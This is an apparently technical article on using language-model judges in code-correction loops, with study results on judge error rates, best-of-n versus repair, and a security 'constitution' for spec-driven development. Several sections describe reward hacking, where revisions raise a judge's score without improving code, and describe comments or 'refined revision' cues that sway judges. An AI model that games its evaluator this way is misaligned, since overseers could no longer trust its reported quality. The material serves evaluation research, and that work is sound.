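A judge may be good at deciding when to stop the loop and advising on revisions, but its final score is poor evidence that the code improved, because the loop runs until that score is high. A judge that accepts faulty code 30% of the time, independently on each run, passes 30 of 100 faulty programs in the first round and about 83 within five, even if no revision fixes any of them. StrongDM's satisfaction score is open to the same objection. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a judge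 working alone counted seven of eight weak tests as repaired, but execution could confirm only one.

As with loops guided by static analyzers, it is safer to measure the result with something not used in the loop, usually tests that neither model has seen. An experiment also needs a control group to show that the judge's advice helped, since a model may improve its code just by trying again. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the control programs go back to the coding model with only the remark that it is uncertain whether they pass. A contest website's grading program then scores the revisions by running them on test cases.

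### A loop for Bash commands, checked by execution

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025), from IBM, evaluates a judge-driven loop by running the code. The setting is IT automation, where a monitoring system detects a fault and a model writes repair commands in Bash, the command language of most Linux machines. Tests for such commands are hard to build, because the result depends on the state of the machine, and they only run offline. A judge that needs neither tests nor a reference answer would be useful there.

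Vo and colleagues gave the judge two metrics. For "functionality matching", the judge lists what the task requires and everything the command does, then compares the two lists in both directions. If the task is to list log files older than a week and the command also deletes them, the command meets every requirement, but the reverse comparison exposes the deletion. For "logic representation", the judge translates the command into pseudocode, a plain outline of its steps, so that Bash's awkward syntax doesn't obscure the logic, and then checks the outline against the requirements.

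In the loop, a coding model writes a command, a separate evaluator applies both metrics, and the coding model revises the command using the verdict and the feedback. Vo and colleagues compared this with a single attempt and with self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own work without the two metrics. They used 150 tasks in three sets of 50. Converted from percentages, the numbers of tasks solved, as checked by execution, were:

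| Coding model | Single attempt | Self-reflection | Separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 113 | 116 | 122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral Large | 98 | 102 | 107 |

Across the three models, the evaluator raised the total number of tasks solved from 294 to 328. Self-reflection alone raised it to 313, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the metrics. The largest improvement, 24 percentage points, came from Llama on a set of system administration tasks, where it solved 38 instead of 26. On each of the other two sets, Llama solved one task fewer with the evaluator than with self-reflection.

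These gains are real improvements in the commands, because they were measured by execution. It is unclear whether the metrics or the additional computation produced the last 15 tasks gained, since the evaluator makes several model calls for each verdict and the comparison did not match compute budgets.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

A judge model can give useful advice only if it can find the fault. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) studied finding faults and repairing them separately. Four small or mid-sized open models wrote C programs for 100 short tasks. For 89 of the tasks, all four programs compiled, and 201 of these 356 programs passed their tests. Each model then judged all 356 without knowing which model had written them.

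Google's Gemma 7B accepted nearly every program, including at least 98% of each model's correct programs and almost all the incorrect ones. Llama 3 8B rejected nearly every program and accepted only 2% to 17% of the correct ones. A loop with Gemma as the judge would almost always stop at the first version, while one with Llama 3 8B would usually run until it used up its budget. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, judged 64% to 67% of the programs correctly, depending on which model had written them. None of the models favored its own code over code from other models.

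A judge model can also have high accuracy and still be useless. When Dolcetti and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about specific security weaknesses, it was right at least 97% of the time but found only 1 of the 25 weaknesses that a static analyzer had reported. Most programs did not have the weakness in question, so a judge that always answered "no" would have scored just as well.

The models did much better when they were given failed tests instead of having to find the faults themselves. For each of the 155 failing programs, they received one failed test at a time, for up to six rounds. Llama 3 70B repaired 59% of the programs, and Llama 3 8B, which was a very poor judge, repaired 41%. The same few tests were used to guide and measure the repairs, so some repaired programs may pass those tests without being correct. Even so, the contrast suggests that a weak judge can prevent a model from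 fixing code it is able to fix.

### How often judges are wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The same eight models wrote most of the code, and people wrote the rest. The researchers used tests to determine which functions were correct, after removing problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

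GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight judges. On Java, it accepted 72% of the correct methods but 50% of the wrong ones. On Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

Crupi and colleagues read a sample of mistakes from all eight models. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge missed a bug. In 32%, it lacked context from the surrounding code, and in 27%, the task description was ambiguous. A third of the wrong rejections were hallucinations, in which the judge criticized statements that did not appear in the code or said that a requirement was missing when the code met it.

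Another of their experiments is especially relevant to correction loops, because every revision rewrites some code. They rewrote correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted, without changing what the functions did, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java methods and 36% of the rewritten Python functions. A changed verdict after a revision is therefore weak evidence that the code's behaviour has changed.

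All the judges also underrated code written by people, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that such code looks less natural to a model. But every human-written method in the test was correct, so any mistake a judge made about one counted as underrating. The methods also included solutions to problems that the models had failed to solve, so some of the apparent bias may reflect harder problems.

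Newer models still have difficulty judging code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested whether judge models could predict which of two pieces of code developers preferred. GPT-5 was right 63% of the time for code completions and 53% for edits made on instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68% and 54%. The judges agreed with developers less than people agreed with one another. In its review of earlier work, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are better judges of code, but that verdicts vary between runs. It also cites a result in which a judge detected deliberately deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

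### Overcorrection and a filter that runs the fix

A judge can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one faulty, and asked whether each program met the requirement. In different conditions, the models had to give only a verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and corrected code.

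For several models, asking the judge to explain its verdict and fix the code mainly made it stricter. Asking for a fix implies that the code is wrong. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval's short Python problems when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix the code. Its rate of wrong acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero.

In the experiment that tested a remedy, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, wrongly rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval solutions under the full prompt and wrongly accepted 1.9% of the faulty ones. In the main comparison, the same model with the same prompt wrongly rejected 36.0% and wrongly accepted 0.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model wrongly accepted about three programs in the remedy experiment and one in the main comparison.

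When the judges rejected correct code, their reasons were mostly about function rather than style. Across all five models, the judges claimed a logic error in 48% of the reasons, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that was not in the task. Even when Claude rightly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation described the symptom correctly 97.5% of the time but identified the type of bug only 65% of the time. A coding model that follows a wrong diagnosis may repair the wrong thing.

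Jin and Chen's remedy, the Fix-guided Verification Filter, uses the judge's own correction as evidence. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o has written from the task description. It then handles the outcome as follows:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection.
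- If the original passes and the fix fails, the judge has damaged working code, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests as information. The rejection stands if this does not settle the matter.

A task might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A judge might reject a solution because it crashes on an empty list, and add a check for that case. The two versions return the same number on every list the task allows, so the filter overturns the rejection.

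For Claude on HumanEval, the filter cut wrong rejections from 46.0% to 8.7%, while wrong acceptances rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the filter runs the benchmark's own tests, which correct solutions are meant to pass. A team with such tests could use them as the gate and would have little need for the judge. Jin and Chen did not report how well the filter works with generated tests alone, which is when a team would need it most.

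The filter also assumes that the written requirement is complete. On the invoice page from the first example, a good judge would object that the code never checks who owns the invoice, and would add the check. If every test logs in as the customer who owns the invoice, the original and the fix behave identically, and the filter overturns a correct rejection. The page needed the ownership check, but under Jin and Chen's classification the judge had "added a requirement".

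### The arithmetic of a judge-gated loop

The two error rates determine what a loop delivers. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the chance that the judge accepts correct code, and *b* the chance that it accepts wrong code. In each round, the judge accepts a correct program with probability *pa* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. If the loop continues until the judge accepts something, then

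share of accepted code that is correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

expected number of rounds = 1 / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The table applies these formulas to a coding model that writes correct code 60% of the time. The strict judge is Claude 4.5 Sonnet using Jin and Chen's full prompt, with and without the filter. The lenient judge is GPT-4-turbo assessing Crupi and colleagues' Java methods. The two studies used different code, so the table illustrates strict and lenient judging and does not rank the models.

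| Judge | *a* | *b* | Accepted code that is correct | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 60% | 1 |
| Strict | 54% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 3.0 |
| Strict, with filter | 91.3% | 3.1% | 97.8% | 1.8 |
| Lenient | 72% | 50% | 68.4% | 1.6 |

The strict judge produces much cleaner code but takes nearly twice as many rounds, and it discards an average of 0.8 correct programs for each one it accepts. The odds that accepted code is correct are *pa* / (1 − *p*)*b*, so the judge multiplies the original odds by *a*/*b*. That ratio is about 28 for the strict judge and 1.4 for the lenient one. The filter hardly changes the ratio, so it saves rounds without making the accepted code noticeably cleaner.

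The difference is larger on a harder task. If only 20% of attempts are correct, 88% of the code that the strict judge accepts is correct, compared with 26% for the lenient judge. However, the loop with the strict judge needs about eight rounds.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the judge's errors are also independent. Real loops break these assumptions. Good advice raises *p* from one round to the next. A false objection can lower it, because the coding model may break correct code to satisfy the judge. A judge that cannot detect a particular fault will pass it every time it appears.

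Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a limit on rounds is a safety measure as well as a way to save money. Suppose the 60% means that the coding model always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40. The strict judge rejects most bad programs in each round, but without a limit it eventually accepts a program for every task, and only 60% of the final code is correct, the same as with no judge. With a limit of three rounds, the judge accepts a program for about 56 tasks, and 96% of those programs are correct. The other 44 tasks go to a person, including six that the model had solved correctly.

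### Revising code to please the judge

So far, the judge's error rates have stayed fixed while the loop runs. But revision can make the judge less accurate, because each round favors whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction loop on college application essays. One copy of a model edited the essays for five rounds while another copy, the judge, scored them and suggested changes. People then graded every version with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round, even though nobody had trained the model to exploit the judge.

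When the judge and the author, both copies of GPT-3.5, saw the same history of earlier rounds, the judge's scores clearly differed from those of the human graders. The difference was not statistically significant when one copy saw more of the history than the other. A third copy, which read one essay at a time and took no part in the editing, gave scores close to the human ones. The problem was milder with GPT-4. These results are a good reason to start the judge with a fresh context in each round, although the effect may be weaker for code, which is harder to improve cosmetically than essays.

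Later evidence from code shows that even choosing among finished programs can have this effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose the program it rated highest from all 16, a form of best-of-n sampling, the gap grew to almost 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. More candidates mainly gave the judge more chances to choose a program it wrongly rated as correct.

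The judge's pass rate can exceed the true rate by at most 1 − *p*, the share of programs that are wrong. Inflated scores can therefore do little harm when the coding model is nearly always right. The danger is greatest on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, where a team would also most want a judge.

Using a panel of judges helps less than one might expect because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Zhou tested three judges from two companies, and they unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that independent errors would produce. Zhou attributes this to all three responding to how plausible the code looks. Having the judge write its own solution before assessing the program worked better. This reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it slightly for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly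 wrong.

Training can have a similar effect to repeated selection. When Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) found that two coding models, one trained with tests as the reward and the other with a judge, produced many programs with invalid syntax but kept high scores from a judge. The study could not establish why this happened and does not attribute it to the training method. A syntax check reported alongside the judge's score would have revealed the problem.

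Some of the features that sway a judge are easy to produce by accident. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of programs in five languages without changing what they did. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top raised the share of wrong Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%. Comments that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. The biases persisted when the judge wrote test cases before giving its verdict.

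A coding model that has just received an objection may well add a comment such as "now handles all edge cases correctly", which could sway the judge. The loop can supply another cue if the judge knows that the answer is a revision. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked judges to choose between two answers to a coding task and added a note about one of them. It tested twelve cues, one of which described one answer as a refined revision and the other as the original draft. Several cues, including this one, moved verdicts towards the answer they favored, which raised accuracy when that answer was better and lowered it when it was not. A note praising irrelevant features cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77% to 63%. The cues had these effects even though the judges were instructed to write their own answer first.

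In a loop, the latest version is always the refined one. A team can reduce these effects by removing comments before the judge reads the code, hiding which version is newer, and showing each pair in both orders. However, a judge that does not see the comments cannot assess whether they are accurate.

### Where a judge is worth having

The best reason to use a judge model is that many qualities of code have no test. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, points out that conventional automatic measures assess readability, usefulness and good practice badly, while expert reviewers are slow and expensive. A judge can assess all three qualities, explain its verdict and suggest improvements.

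On some tasks, judge models' scores come close to people's. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for building and repairing web pages, compared judges with human ratings on 200 samples. Claude Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.76 to 0.81. These results are much better than GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of developers' preferences, but the tasks differ. Telling good pages from bad ones across a wide range is easier than choosing between two similar pieces of code. A correction loop often has to choose between similar pieces, since a revision may differ from the previous version by a few lines.

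Letting judges run the code can also help. Zhou suggests that running checks can help where a judge cannot reliably solve the problem itself. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* points to evidence that judges that run code and judges that only read it have different strengths and work best together. Running the code can show whether a claimed logic error is real, while reading it may reveal a missing requirement that nobody thought to test.

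A judge that runs code can also turn its objection into a test, similar to the proofs that Anthropic requires from its review agents. The coding model would then have a specific failure to fix, which is the kind of feedback that helped even the small Llama, and a person could check the objection without relying on the judge's opinion. The team could keep the test in CI, where it would catch the same fault in later changes without another call to the judge. Good judgments are expensive, however. Opus cost $4.66 per sample in *WebCompass*, so a loop with three such verdicts would cost about $14 for the judging alone.

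## A test of correction methods at equal cost

In most of the experiments so far, including those with LLMLOOP and IaC-Guard-V, the correction loop made several model calls and its baseline made one. A gain may therefore come from the feedback or from having more chances to get the code right. Allowing every method the same number of model calls can separate these two effects.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) was an early comparison of this kind, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model. At an equal budget, having a model repair its failed programs did not always produce more working programs than generating new ones from the original prompt, especially when the budget was small. Variety seemed to matter more in the initial programs than in the repairs.

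That study measured only correctness. Kadam's 2026 experiment also covers maintainability, efficiency and security, for which the published evidence is more limited than it first appears. Kadam reviewed 628 studies and found that about three quarters of the techniques improved the quality they targeted. But only 70 of the studies checked the effect on another quality, such as how making code more secure affected its readability, and few studies gave the baseline the same amount of computation.

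### Two uses for the same checks

Kadam tested ten techniques on four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Three of the techniques fine-tune the model, so they ran only on Gemma. Budgets were 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task, including calls to a critic or reviewer. These tests and the comparisons described below took 13.7 million requests and cost about $70,000.

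Best-of-n sampling, one of the ten, served as the baseline. With a budget of four calls, it works as follows:

1. The model writes four versions of the program from the same prompt, without seeing its other versions.
2. A program runs each version on the examples in the task description and drops those that fail.
3. Three analyzers, including Bandit and Pylint, look for problems in the remaining versions and weight them by severity.
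4. The version with the lowest weighted total wins.

The analyzer loop follows Blyth and colleagues' design. It sends the same analyzers' findings back to the model and keeps a revision only if the revised code passes the same examples and has fewer findings. The experiment therefore compares using the same checks to guide revisions with using them to choose among finished programs.

Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its own code and then revises it, uses two calls per round, as does a version with a separate reviewer role. The other techniques were an instruction to write high-quality code, a planning step, and retrieval of style guides and secure examples. Each needs only one call, so the rest of the budget went to more samples, ranked in the same way as the baseline's.

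### Mostly ties

Analyzer counts favor best-of-n because its ranker uses them to choose among candidates. Kadam therefore leads with four measures that the ranker does not use. The first is cognitive complexity, which rises when code is deeply nested or its control flow jumps around. The second is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, for readability and maintainability. The last two, *BaxBench* and a smaller benchmark called CWEval, run the code to check whether it is both correct and secure.

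Each technique was compared with best-of-4 on four measures for each of four models, giving 16 comparisons per technique. The table counts the comparisons in which the difference was larger than the 95% interval, a margin that accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark included.

| Technique, four calls | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 |
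| Planning | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Separate reviewer | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Analyzer loop | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Best-of-4 matched or beat each technique in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons, but a large share of those were ties. Half of the techniques' 38 losses came from the judge's scores, and judges are easily swayed by appearances. When Kadam and a colleague rated several hundred programs by hand, without knowing which technique had produced them, every technique's average was within 0.19 points of best-of-n's on a five-point scale, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.26 points. The safest reading is that planning, self-criticism and the other techniques improved the results little more than drawing the same number of samples would have.

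With one call, the quality instruction increased maintainability issues on all four models. For the larger Gemma model, they rose from 26.5 to 33.6 per thousand lines. Choosing the best of four samples with a ranker lowered the figure to 19.2 without the instruction and 24.7 with it. An unmatched comparison of 24.7 with the single-call figure of 26.5 would make the instruction look slightly helpful, when the improvement came from the ranker.

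### Gains on the analyzer's own count

The analyzer loop was the only technique without fine-tuning that clearly and consistently beat best-of-n on anything, and it did so on the issues that analyzers count. These are the results for the larger Gemma model:

| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score | Correct and secure on *BaxBench* | Correct on HumanEval+ | Correct on new contest problems |
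|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 33.0% | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Self-Refine | 24.6 | 4.21 | 35.0% | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 4.16 | 35.5% | 92.3% | 28.8% |
| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 38.4% | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 19.2 | 4.48 | 40.1% | 94.0% | 29.1% |

On every model, the loop's code had just over 60% fewer maintainability issues than a single attempt. Its lead over best-of-4 did not extend to the tests that run the code, where the share of correct and secure programs did not clearly differ between the two methods on either security benchmark for any of the four models. The judge rated the loop's code below best-of-4's on every model, but preferred it to a single attempt on three of the four. Fine-tuning similarly brought clear gains on analyzer counts and almost none elsewhere.

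The loop also lowered correctness on HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval problems with 80 times as many tests. With the larger Gemma model, the loop scored 9.94 points lower than a single attempt, a loss of about 16 of the 164 problems, even though each revision had to pass a few examples.

Best-of-n has the same weakness, because its ranker uses the same few examples. On this model, its HumanEval+ score fell from 94.0% with four samples to 90.9% with sixteen. Kadam suggests that with more candidates, the ranker more often finds a wrong program that is minimal, has few warnings and passes the examples. Zhou's judge model had a similar problem when choosing among 16 programs.

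No technique clearly differed from a single attempt on problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. Kadam offers two explanations for the loss on HumanEval+. The models may have seen its problems in training, so that any revision moves them away from a remembered solution. Or a model that already scores 96% may have so little room to improve that revision can do little except lower its score.

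The contest result offers limited reassurance, because its uncertainty of about 6 points could hide a loss like the one on HumanEval+. There, the loop's net loss was about one correct program in ten. Only 27.7% of the contest solutions were correct to begin with, so the same proportional loss would lower the contest score by less than 3 points. A set of older problems that still postdate Gemma's training data provides better reassurance. The loop raised the score on those problems from 69.9% to 79.5%, so it does not damage correct code everywhere.

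The analyzer loop compares less well on larger tasks. DeepSWE, released in July 2026, consists of 113 long programming tasks in real repositories. Kadam ran it on thirteen models, counting each complete run of a coding agent as one call. With Opus 5.5, the loop solved 66.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for a single run, a clear difference. Across all thirteen models, the loop scored below a single run on eleven and below best-of-4 on every one. Many of these gaps are small, and the models all worked on the same tasks, so the results are not independent. Kadam concludes that the loss of correctness largely disappears on unseen tasks, but the DeepSWE scores suggest that some of it remains.

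### One win in 66

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model, choosing the most cited in each family and the recent ones with the largest reported gains. Each technique ran in its published configuration, with a limit of 16 calls per task.

Of the 66 techniques, 51 beat a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted, roughly as a reader of the original papers would expect. Best-of-n, which averaged 4.19 calls per task, was much harder to beat. On the main measure of its target quality, one technique was better than best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, 22 were worse, and 43 showed no clear difference.

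Even the one win may be luck. If a technique is exactly as good as the baseline, a 95% interval will still wrongly show a difference 5% of the time, half of it in the technique's favor. With 66 such techniques, the expected number of false wins is

66 × 0.025 = 1.65,

and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁶⁶, or about 81%.

The 22 losses are far too many to be due to chance, so some techniques probably are worse than best-of-n, and those will rarely produce a false win. If only the other 44 comparisons could produce one, the expected number of false wins is 1.1, and the chance of at least one is still about 67%.

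CodeChain, which has a model revise its code around reusable modules, scored highest on Pylint, with 8.18 out of 10 against 7.69 for best-of-n. But its code was correct less often. On HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark, it was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for best-of-n and 93.8% for a single attempt.

The security techniques repeat the analyzer loop's pattern. Of the 29 that target security, 23 produced fewer warnings than best-of-n from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of code that was both correct and secure. Surikov's repair pipeline is a good example:

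| Method | Model calls per task | Programs the detector flagged | Correct and secure on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Surikov's pipeline | 9.4 | 22.9% | 56.1% |
| Best-of-n | 4.2 | 26.6% | 57.1% |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 26.1% | 58.2% |

The pipeline scored about 8 points higher on CWEval than a single attempt. Sampling did about as well with fewer than half the calls, though the pipeline left fewer warnings.

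The measured benefit of techniques for producing faster code also depends on the benchmark. All 22 techniques beat a single attempt on a benchmark that measures running time, but only 9 did on one that counts processor instructions. Running time can vary by 12% between identical runs, while instruction counts vary by about 0.03%.

The techniques varied widely in the number of calls they used, so Kadam also compared each family with a version of best-of-n that used a similar number. By point estimates alone, 19 of the 66 techniques beat this baseline on every measure of their target, compared with 16 in the first comparison. The multi-agent pipelines, which used the most calls at about eight per task, did worse than before, with one win in ten instead of three.

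### How far the result reaches

Kadam is the study's only author and works at Cerby, which funded the study and employs the people who checked the ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies, extracted their data and judged the code, and it was also one of the models tested. Kadam also used a second judge, from OpenAI, which gave broadly similar scores. Of the 52 reimplemented techniques that Kadam could check against a published number, 48 came within 5% of it.

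The head-to-head used only one mid-sized model, Gemma, and a technique that fails with it might work with a stronger one. The main comparison partly addresses this, because Kadam repeated it on nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On all nine, best-of-4 left fewer maintainability issues than prompting, planning, self-refinement, a reviewer or retrieval, though its ranker selects for code with fewer of these issues. On seven of the nine, it also produced more correct and secure code on CWEval than any of those techniques.

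A more important limitation for the pipelines described earlier is that most of the tasks asked for a short piece of Python. On DeepSWE's longer tasks, best-of-4 had no obvious advantage over a separate reviewer. The reviewer scored higher with Opus 5.5 (76.6% against 71.9%), best-of-4 scored higher with Gemini 4 Argon (80.3% against 78.1%), and GPT-6.1 Sol did about equally well with both. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents mostly do longer tasks like these, so the experiment is weak evidence against their reviewers.

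Giving each method the same number of calls also doesn't quite equalize their cost. The loops stopped when their checks passed and used about 60% of their calls on average, while best-of-n used nearly all of its calls. A call that repairs code may also be much longer or shorter than one that writes it from scratch. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) counted tokens instead, and its results favored repair. On HumanEval, repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens with all four. Kadam points out that the two methods ran at different temperatures, so repair may not account for all of the difference.

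For small models, the evidence points the other way. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight tries at each problem. Fresh attempts solved the most problems at the two smaller sizes, matched the best method at the largest, and cost the least at all three. A placebo condition separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the failed program. Real test feedback was no better than the placebo at any size. The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when they saw their own failed program than when they started again. A plausible explanation is that weak models copy their own mistakes while stronger ones can find them, which would also fit *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, where repair became more competitive as models improved.

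Finally, Kadam's baseline also depends on checks, because it uses tests and analyzers to choose among four independent attempts. Choosing at random would, on average, do no better than making one attempt, so best-of-n's advantage comes from those checks. A team with no tests and no analyzers cannot use this baseline and would have to let a judge model choose, with the problems that Zhou found.

### Repairing or regenerating

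For a small, self-contained piece of code with decent tests, a team should probably try regeneration first. It is simple to build, and the attempts can run at the same time, whereas each round of a repair loop has to wait for the previous one. Kadam advises running best-of-n with the analyzers already in the pipeline before adopting anything more elaborate, and comparing the two at the same number of calls.

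Repair makes more sense when CI blocks every security issue the analyzers detect. On a set of security-sensitive tasks, 35.6% of the larger Gemma model's best-of-4 programs still had at least one such issue, compared with 15.4% after the analyzer loop. The team could sample first and then repair only the issues left in the chosen version, but it should rerun its own tests after each repair, since the examples in the prompt did not protect correctness on HumanEval+.

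Regenerating a large change is harder to justify. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task on its High setting, so four complete attempts would cost about $27. Asking the agent to fix two lines would usually cost far less. The evidence for sampling is also weakest for large changes.

A better model may help more than either method. Opus 5.5 wrote correct and secure code on 58.5% of the *BaxBench* tasks in a single attempt. The larger Gemma model scored 40.1% with best-of-4, its best result with any of the ten techniques.

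Neither method supplies a requirement that nobody stated, such as the invoice page's ownership check. Once a reviewer notices the omission, the team can either ask the model to repair the page or add the requirement to the original request and regenerate it. Regenerating looks safer with a small model, because the prompt doesn't include the faulty page.

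## A security constitution for a banking application

An agent would be less likely to forget an ownership check if every task came with the company's security requirements. Marri's *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026) tests this idea on a banking application that handles customers, accounts and transfers. One developer built it with Claude in two weeks using a constitution of 15 security rules, and Marri reports 73% fewer weaknesses than in a version built without them. The paper clearly explains how such a constitution works but is weak evidence of how much the rules help.

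The name "constitution" is an analogy with political constitutions, whose principles govern all later laws. Marri also adapts Constitutional AI's idea that written principles can guide a model, but puts the rules in the prompt instead of training the model on them. A later check compares the code with the rules. "Spec-driven" means the developer first describes what the program should do, and the model works from that description instead of a series of chat requests. Marri fixes the rules in advance because developers forget to repeat requirements or omit ones that seem obvious.

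### The parts of a rule

Each rule has six parts. This one is directed against SQL injection, in which text from an attacker runs as a database command:

```
identifier:  SEC-002
weakness:    CWE-89, SQL injection
level:       MUST
constraint:  Database queries use parameterized statements
             or ORM methods exclusively.
pattern:     Build the query with SQLAlchemy's select().
rationale:   Text from a user could otherwise run as SQL.
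```

The published list of rules contains only the first four parts, so the last two lines paraphrase Marri's examples. A parameterized statement sends the query and the user's values to the database separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. An ORM (object-relational mapper) is a library that builds such queries from objects in the program. SQLAlchemy is a common one for Python.

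Each rule's level follows an internet standard in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and MAY marks an option. All 15 of Marri's rules use MUST or MUST NOT, so the level does not distinguish between them. The CWE number lets a reader match the rule with an analyzer's findings. The rationale is for cases that the pattern does not fit.

Marri says a constitution should specify what must be true of the code and leave the choice of technology open. Several rules name a technology anyway, such as bcrypt for storing passwords. This is probably an advantage, because vague principles like "use secure coding practices" had produced inconsistent results, and Marri reports that compliance improved once the rules named a weakness and a pattern.

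Rule SEC-010 requires a check of the user's permissions on every access to a resource. It would cover the invoice page even though the engineer never mentioned ownership in the request.

### How Spec Kit carries the rules towards the code

Marri used Spec Kit, a set of templates, scripts and agent commands that GitHub released in September 2025. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) compares coding agents to literal-minded pair programmers who need unambiguous instructions. The constitution is a Markdown file in the project, and Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) describes its contents as non-negotiable principles. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, the main commands run in this order:

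1. `/speckit.constitution` writes the rules, once per project.
2. `/speckit.specify` turns a plain description into a specification of what a feature should do and why.
3. `/speckit.plan` adds the technology and the design.
4. `/speckit.tasks` breaks the plan into an ordered list of tasks.
5. `/speckit.implement` has the agent carry out the tasks.

Suppose customers should be able to list their transactions above a certain amount. The specification describes the list. The plan should then require all queries to go through SQLAlchemy, which satisfies SEC-002, and one of the agent's tasks should be to write this query with SQLAlchemy.

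The constitution has the most influence at the planning stage. The plan template, which the documentation host Mintlify reproduces, includes a "Constitution Check" that the plan must pass before research begins and again after the design. But the template also has a table for violations, with columns for why each one is needed and which simpler alternative the agent rejected. An agent can therefore depart from a non-negotiable principle if it writes a justification and nobody objects.

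An optional command, `/speckit.analyze`, compares the specification, plan and tasks before the agent writes any code. It rates a conflict with the constitution as critical, according to Context7's *Spec Kit*.

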